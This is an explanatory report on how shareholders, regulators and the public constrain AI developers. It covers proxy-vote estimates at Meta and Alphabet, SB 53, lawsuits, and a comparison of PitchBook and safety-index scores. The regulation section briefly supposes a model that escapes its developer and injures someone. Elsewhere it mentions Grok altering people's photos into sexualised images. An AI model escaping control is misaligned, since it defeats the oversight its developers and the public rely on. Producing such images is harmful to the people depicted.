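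503.7 ÷ (503.7 + 4,446.9 − 3,418.9) = 503.7 ÷ 1,531.7 = 32.9%

Meta doesn't publish how Zuckerberg voted. If he didn't vote all his shares, other shareholders cast more of the opposing votes and outside support was below 32.9%, so that figure is closer to a maximum than a best guess.

The table repeats the calculation for other votes in 2026. For Alphabet, it excludes the 7,706 million votes held by directors and executives. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), the source of the vote counts, instead excludes all ten-vote shares and so gets higher figures, such as 37.6% for the proposal on AI data. Some of the ten-vote shares belong to people who have left their posts at the company, and nobody outside knows how they voted.

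| Proposal | Company | Official support | Outside holders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| One vote for every share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 82.8% |
| Report on the data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on the data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 32.8% |
| Report on AI-made misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Report on climate commitments | Meta | 6.9% | 22.3% |
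| Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres | Alphabet | 7.3% | 19.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 10.0% |

Including the founders' votes obscures a good deal of support among outside shareholders, but those shareholders alone would still have rejected every AI proposal in the table. They did overwhelmingly want equal voting rights.

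Investors may want more power without agreeing on how to use it. Glass Lewis thinks they are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. That would explain why a proposal to make Alphabet's already busy audit committee responsible for overseeing AI won 10% of the vote, while a proposal for a report, which would leave the decision to the board, won more.

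Amazon has no ten-vote shares, and its results look less unusual after this adjustment. A shareholder proposal asking Amazon to explain how AI data centres fit with its climate goals got 18.4% of the vote in 2026, the highest official figure for any AI proposal at the three companies. The adjusted estimates for similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet are slightly higher.

Support for the same proposals hardly changed in a year. The proposal on AI data got 9.9% of the vote at Meta in 2025, and 12.4% at Alphabet according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Glass Lewis put support for Amazon's climate proposal that year at 20.1%, but *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals*, from ICCR, a coalition of religious and other investors, gives 23.2%. The fall in the average between 2025 and 2026 therefore seems to come mostly from weaker new proposals. One of them,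 for a council to give Amazon's workers a say on AI, got 0.001%, which suggests that someone raised it at the meeting itself, after most shareholders had already voted.

Microsoft shareholders have been more willing to support a proposal about the uses of AI. In 2025, more than 26% voted for a report on whether customers such as armies use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Shareholders will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. The 56 shareholders behind the new proposal hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's stock, compared with $80 million for last year's 60, but that is still a tiny part of the company. The board opposes this and the other three shareholder proposals on the ballot, according to the German article *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

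None of the proposals at Meta or Alphabet specifically addressed losing control of a model or pausing development. The meetings also took place in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so the results don't reflect shareholders' reaction to it.

### Investors who disagree with each other

The popular proposal on AI data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, although religious and ethical funds file many of these resolutions. The proposal covers risks to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare", so a fund worried about copyright lawsuits and one worried about privacy could both vote for it. The result doesn't show how many voters had the public's welfare in mind.

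Other proposals at Alphabet came from a Canadian church's pension plan and from Vancity, a Canadian investment manager. NorthStar Asset Management (2026) campaigned for equal voting rights at Meta. It argued that Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with 14% of the economic interest, and that this "has insulated management from accountability". Supporters of founder control can answer that Meta became one of the world's most valuable companies under this arrangement and that shareholders knew the terms when they bought.

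Most shareholders who want equal voting rights at Meta still own its shares. They evidently dislike founder control, but not enough to give up the returns. Their votes show an objection that demand for the shares hides, but the votes alone might exaggerate how much it matters to investors.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to bring objections to a vote. For the 2026 meetings, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals that year, and none went to a vote. In 2025, when the SEC still reviewed such requests, four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached the ballot. In September 2026 the SEC's chair proposed ending the agency's oversight of the process entirely, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Microsoft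 has promised to keep its existing rules on who may submit a proposal, but only for a year.

A defeated proposal can still influence a company. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal about the audit committee with prompting Alphabet to create a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which Alphabet then cited as a reason to vote no. But Alphabet created that committee eight months before the vote and may have had other reasons, and the committee met only once that year.

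### What a regulator can prove

A regulator who accuses a developer of carelessness must identify the rule it broke and have evidence that a judge will accept if the developer challenges the decision in court. It's much easier to prove that a company published no safety framework, missed a deadline or made a false statement than to prove that its managers used poor judgement. So the new state laws, and much of the EU's code, consist of duties to document things and submit them by a certain date.

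Besides being convenient, clear rules let companies find out in advance what the law requires and oblige officials to treat companies alike. They also make it harder to punish a company for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done with Anthropic. An official who could punish any developer he considered irresponsible could easily misuse that power in the same way.

But written duties can reward the wrong company. One developer might publish its framework and every report on time, but set its danger thresholds so high that no model reaches them, and then release a model that frightens the company's own researchers. A competitor might discover that its model has escaped and caused an injury, spend two weeks shutting the model down and warning the people affected, and report the incident to California a week late.

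The second company has broken SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million, while the first may owe nothing. Many people would still rather live next to the second company's data centre.

OpenAI could have stopped a test in June, but SB 53 doesn't specify when a developer must do so. Broader laws, such as those California used to sue OpenAI, can cover bad judgement, but companies have more trouble predicting what they forbid.

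The SEC checks whether a prospectus tells investors about a risk, but doesn't decide whether the company should be allowed to take it. Anthropic could warn of an accident too large to insure against and then sell its shares, because the regulator's task was to make sure buyers knew about the risk.

Officials also face different consequences from investors. They earn nothing when a model succeeds, and they may lose their jobs or the next election after a disaster they could have prevented. That should make them cautious. But politicians can also lose votes if companies leave their state or if China seems to be winning, and a defence secretary mainly fears lacking a tool his soldiers need.

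Governments disagree among themselves even more openly than investors do, so a developer can't assume that all regulators want the same thing from it. In 2026, California sued OpenAI for being reckless, while the Pentagon punished Anthropic for being too restrictive.

### What the public can see and do

A member of the public may lose much more than money and, unlike an investor, can't reduce the risk by selling shares. A woman whose photo Grok altered could be harmed without owning xAI shares or even using X. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) starts from the premise that an AI downturn would also hurt people who own no AI stocks, for instance through their jobs. Suppliers have invested billions in the developers that buy from them, so trouble at one large developer could quickly reach its suppliers and their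 workers.

Most people learn about a developer from its products and the news. They can't see what happened in a test, and very few will ever read a safety framework. The public therefore judges conduct quickly after visible harm, such as a sexualised picture or a hacked health service, but is slow to notice a change of policy. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, people using Claude saw no immediate difference, although the withdrawal may matter more in the long run than many scandals.

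People who are worried about a developer often keep using its product. This need not be hypocritical, because one person leaving achieves very little. Someone who cancels a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription takes $240 a year from a company with annual revenue of about $50 billion, or roughly one part in 200 million. The company will behave no differently, and the user will have lost a useful tool.

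Someone who uses ChatGPT can sensibly vote for strict AI laws, because a law binds everyone at once. So although the number of ChatGPT users is very good evidence that people find the product useful, its growth after the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that they trusted OpenAI or opposed regulation.

Voters in an election choose between whole programmes, so someone who wants safety audits may vote for a candidate who opposes audits but has tax or healthcare policies they prefer. Even a strong and widespread wish for safer AI can therefore have little effect on who wins.

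People can sue without persuading a majority first, and the lawsuits so far mostly concern harm to particular people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. The three teenagers suing xAI over Grok's images also allege harm to themselves.

These plaintiffs can point to a victim and records of what the chatbot wrote or drew. They still have to show that the company was legally at fault and, in a case about a death, that the chatbot helped cause it. But a court can examine one family's evidence without deciding how dangerous AI is in general.

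It is much harder to sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened than over an injury that has. American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has occurred or is about to, and a small chance that everyone will be harmed in ten years is unlikely to qualify. After a catastrophe, many people would have such an injury, but the company might not have enough money to pay them. The threat of private lawsuits therefore gives developers a strong reason to protect individual users, such as vulnerable teenagers, but a much weaker reason to prevent the worst accidents.

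State attorneys general can partly fill this gap because they can sue on behalf of the public without having been injured themselves. California's nuisance suit and Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI are meant to stop dangerous work before more people are hurt. Advocacy groups have fewer options and can't seek penalties under SB 53.

Members of the public also have different and sometimes conflicting concerns. A parent may worry most about chatbots and an illustrator about her income, while someone who has read about loss of control may worry most about a disaster that the other two don't think is likely. A nurse whose pension fund owns Alphabet shares may want strict rules even though her retirement depends partly on Alphabet's profits. People who say they want safer AI could still disagree about which company is the safest.

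### Two scorecards from the summer of 2026

Two scorecards published within weeks of each other show that investors and safety experts ask different questions about AI companies. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) scored the companies as businesses for PitchBook. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July, graded them on a US grade-point scale with a maximum of 4.3.

| | PitchBook, June | AI Safety Index, July |
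|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.2 | 2.66 |
| xAI | 5.0 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 2.28 |

Anthropic ranks first in both PitchBook's scores and the AI Safety Index, while OpenAI and xAI swap places. The gap between those two is 0.2 points in PitchBook's scores (2% of the scale) and 1.63 points in the AI Safety Index (38% of the scale). PitchBook therefore found them about equally good as businesses, while the safety reviewers found OpenAI far better.

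OpenAI got a higher grade than xAI in all six domains of the safety index. The gap was widest in Governance and in Current Harms, where Grok's images lowered xAI's grade. PitchBook scores companies on five factors: capital efficiency (how much revenue a company gets from the money it has raised), the quality of its revenue, its independence in computing, its governance, and how well it can hold off competitors. None of these measures harm to other people, so the image scandal could lower xAI's score only by affecting one of them, for example by driving away customers.

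Rolfes doesn't publish the separate factor scores for xAI and OpenAI, so any explanation of xAI's small lead is partly guesswork. Capital efficiency probably isn't the reason, because he calculates that xAI has $0.07 of annual revenue for every dollar it has raised, while OpenAI has $0.16.

Computing is a likelier reason. xAI's parent company has enough capacity to rent some to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, whereas OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Computing counts for 15% of PitchBook's score. If xAI scored two points higher than OpenAI on it, that would add:

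0.15 × 2 = 0.3

This is more than the gap between them. A one-point lead on governance, which counts for 20%, would also be enough to account for the gap. Rolfes describes Anthropic's structure as simpler than OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's foundation and several legal entities count against it. An investor may dislike a foundation that can halt a profitable release, while a safety reviewer may give OpenAI credit for it.

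Three companies are too few to show either that safety helps a business succeed, as Anthropic's example might suggest, or that the two have little to do with each other. Three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six and agree on the top company one time in three.

Even a real connection between safety and revenue could have several causes. Anthropic's reputation for safety may attract the businesses that provide 80% of its revenue, or its revenue may pay for the safety staff and the detailed reports that reviewers like. Good management might also explain both.

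Adding companies would help, but these are the only three on both lists. PitchBook's other two are Databricks, which sells data software, and SSI, which has no revenue yet. PitchBook didn't score Google DeepMind or Meta, whose AI work is part of much larger businesses, or any Chinese developers. Repeated scores for the same companies would be more useful, especially if analysts could see whether customers and revenue changed after a developer's safety grade rose or fell.
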